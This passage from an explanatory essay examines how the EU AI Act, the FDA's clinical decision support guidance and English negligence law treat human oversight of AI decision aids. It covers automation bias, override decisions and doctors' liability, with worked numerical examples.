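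Awareness of automation bias could make decisions worse. In the earlier example, an operator with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% gains 63 correct decisions in 10,000. Suppose a course on automation bias makes her warier of every recommendation, so that her hit rate rises to 90% and her false-alarm rate to 15%. She would then lose 36 correct decisions in 10,000 instead of gaining 63. Article 14 has no matching requirement about algorithm aversion.

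The Act also places some responsibility on the provider. Human oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, and the provider can build oversight measures into the system. One such measure could be software that withholds the pneumonia score when the chart lists asthma.

The Act requires more for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. Since either person can block a match, two reviewers block more false matches than one would, but also more true ones. If each independently rejects 60% of false matches and 10% of true ones, together they block 84% of the false matches and 19% of the true ones.

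None of these requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement.
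- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices.

A medical device counts as high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it, as Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. The medical device industry lobbied for a separate route to compliance, but MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that lawmakers kept medical technology under the high-risk requirements. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, those requirements would no longer apply directly to AI medical devices under a separate Commission proposal to revise the device rules. If it is adopted, clinical aids might never come directly under Article 14.

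### The FDA's test of independent review

In 2016, the US Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, which frees it from the Food and Drug Administration's device rules. To qualify, software must meet four conditions, which the agency interprets in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information of the kind in a patient's record or in published studies, and it must support a professional's decision without directing it. Finally, it must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on that recommendation.

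To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers identify the intended patients, list the inputs, and explain in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. The explanation should let a professional judge the algorithm's limits for her own patients, including those from groups in which its performance is untested or highly variable. The software should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data for each patient.

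Whether such a review exposes a failure depends on why the aid fails. A pharmacist who sees that a kidney estimate uses only creatinine, age and sex can work out that it does not account for muscle mass, provided she knows that muscle mass matters. The asthma error is harder to find this way, because asthma would be on the list of inputs and a physician would naturally assume that it raised the risk score. To find the error, she would have to see how asthma had changed the score.

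The FDA does expect makers to provide some information of that kind. In one of its examples, a tool trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics uses a patient's record to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent, but the tool still fails the fourth condition, partly because the professional can't see which variables mattered most to the recommendation.

Software for urgent decisions fails the condition however well its makers explain it, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. An alarm that detects sepsis from a patient's record is therefore a medical device. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for a tool that estimates future cardiovascular risk from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it would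 if the tool predicted an event within 24 hours.

The January 2026 revision moved this limit from the third condition to the fourth without changing the overall approach, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The revision also left "time critical" undefined.

Classifying an alarm as a device puts it under FDA oversight but doesn't give the doctor who hears it more time. The guidance also doesn't cover what makers of such devices must then do, so it can't show whether anyone has to test how well doctors recognise the alarm's errors.

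The FDA's treatment of urgent decisions assumes that professionals judge a recommendation by examining its basis, which takes time. The assumption is reasonable when they have to discover the failure themselves, as the clinicians who saw heat maps of chest X-rays had to. But a physician who already knows about the asthma error only needs to check whether the chart mentions asthma, which she can do in an emergency.

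For decisions that aren't urgent, the exemption assumes that a professional with enough time and information can rely on her own judgement. The Royal Majesty's officers had plenty of both and still relied on the GPS. The legal condition concerns what the software is *intended* to enable, and the FDA mentions usability testing only as something developers may need "in some cases".

### Negligence when following and when overriding

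A harmed patient may sue the doctor for following the aid or for overriding it. Berz examines both claims under English negligence law. The cases she discusses are not about AI advice, so her conclusions are arguments about how courts should apply existing principles to it.

The basic test for medical negligence comes from *Bolam* (1957), in which a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy because he had received neither a muscle relaxant nor restraint. The court found no negligence, since responsible doctors disagreed about both precautions. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that the professional opinion supporting a doctor's decision must have a logical basis. A doctor is therefore not negligent merely because her decision turned out badly or because other doctors would have decided differently.

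Suppose a doctor follows a dosing program's recommendation for the man with wasted muscles, and the drug harms him. If a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, has endorsed the program, Berz thinks that relying on it is reasonable at first sight. But the doctor must also pay attention to the limits stated in the guidance and the manual. If either mentions muscle wasting, she will find it much harder to defend the dose, and she could be answerable for forgetting that limitation even if the manual lists forty of them.

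Berz argues that if an aid is known to do worse in a group the patient belongs to, the doctor may also have to tell him about the extra risk of misdiagnosis before he consents. A lack of testing in that group may not be enough to create this duty.

The patient would still have to prove that a careful decision would probably have spared him the harm. In the invented regime where the operator is right 70% of the time and her errors are independent of the aid's, she would have decided correctly in 70% of the cases the aid got wrong, which is enough to make a correct decision more likely than not. If she were right only 45% of the time, the figures would count against the patient, even though following the aid was a mistake. But courts are reluctant to decide causation on such statistics and usually want evidence about the particular case.

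Suppose a doctor overrides an aid that is more accurate than doctors on average, and the aid was right. Berz argues that this alone does not make her negligent. The patient would have to show that the aid's superiority was decisive for this patient and this doctor. The doctor could have a duty to follow the aid's advice only if the aid had regulatory approval and official endorsement, suited the case, and gave output she could interpret in clinical terms. Even then, she could depart from the advice for a good reason, such as something particular to the patient or a recognised limitation of the aid.

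Under this approach, the three physicians who admit a low-risk pneumonia patient would justify the decision differently. The one who read "asthma" on the chart can cite a recognised limitation. The one whose patient looked worse than the score suggested needs to identify what he saw, because Berz would not accept "mere unease" as a reason for declining to use an endorsed tool. The third can cite the patient's wishes, since Berz lists informed refusal among the possible explanations.

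Negligence law suits selective override fairly well, but it does little to discourage a high false-alarm rate. An operator whose false alarms make her less accurate than the aid may still be able to defend every override if she records a plausible clinical reason each time. This is because a court judges a single decision, and the harm from poor selection shows up only across many patients.

Good records matter in both kinds of claim. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had not taken legally required noise measurements, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, the court drew no such inference from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz thinks the same reasoning could apply to a hospital that fails to preserve an aid's output or a doctor's response to it. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk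 systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs may show that the doctor overrode the aid, but not that she had noticed the man's arms.

### Can people do what the rules require?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules on human oversight assign people a task they cannot perform. He proposes instead requiring institutions to justify and evaluate a system before using it, and then submit it to democratic review. Sargeant and colleagues argue only that laws that depend on people for protection may be inadequate if people don't provide it. They note that the law in many countries treats human involvement as a primary safeguard, while a growing literature casts doubt on its reliability, especially when people lack training, time or information about the case.

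*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the requirement that providers enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, because the duty is hard to enforce and its focus on providers neglects how the system's design and the setting where people use it can cause the bias. For example, a provider can warn doctors about automation bias in the manual, but it does not decide how many patients they have to see during a night shift.

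The experiments and field records support Green's criticism when the task is to catch any error an aid makes. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm, and biased predictions misled hospital clinicians, but nobody had told either group where the aid was weak. These results are much weaker evidence about a doctor who knows one failure regime and can see the cue that signals it.

The AI Act gives overseers more than a right to refuse. Article 13 requires disclosure, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The evidence for these measures is mixed. The bail judges had all the authority they needed, so authority alone is not enough. Lessons helped people with the road photographs, but a card disclosing the AI's accuracy did not. Similar lessons did not help with exam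 questions.

The Allegheny County hotline is the best real example for the defence, but its workers had no warning of the faulty scores and may simply have judged the families well. None of these studies tested whether clinicians who had learned about a specific failure regime could recognise it among ordinary patients. The defence is therefore plausible for narrow, well-described regimes but unproven in clinical practice, where the law may matter most.

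Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding an aid's uncertain predictions and leaving people to decide those cases without its advice risks unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act, because some groups would more often lose the aid's help and face slower, less consistent decisions. They think a visible warning is legally safer because the person still sees the prediction, but they don't claim to know whether it leads to better decisions.

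A hospital could adopt part of Green's proposal by testing its own staff before relying on them. Suppose it mixed 50 cases from a documented failure regime with 200 ordinary ones, and staff flagged 40 of the failure-regime cases and 10 of the ordinary ones. Allowing for chance, their hit rate would be roughly 69% to 91% and their false-alarm rate 2% to 8%. Even with a 69% hit rate and an 8% false-alarm rate, they would do slightly better than the aid in the invented example. Articles 13 and 14 do not require such a test.
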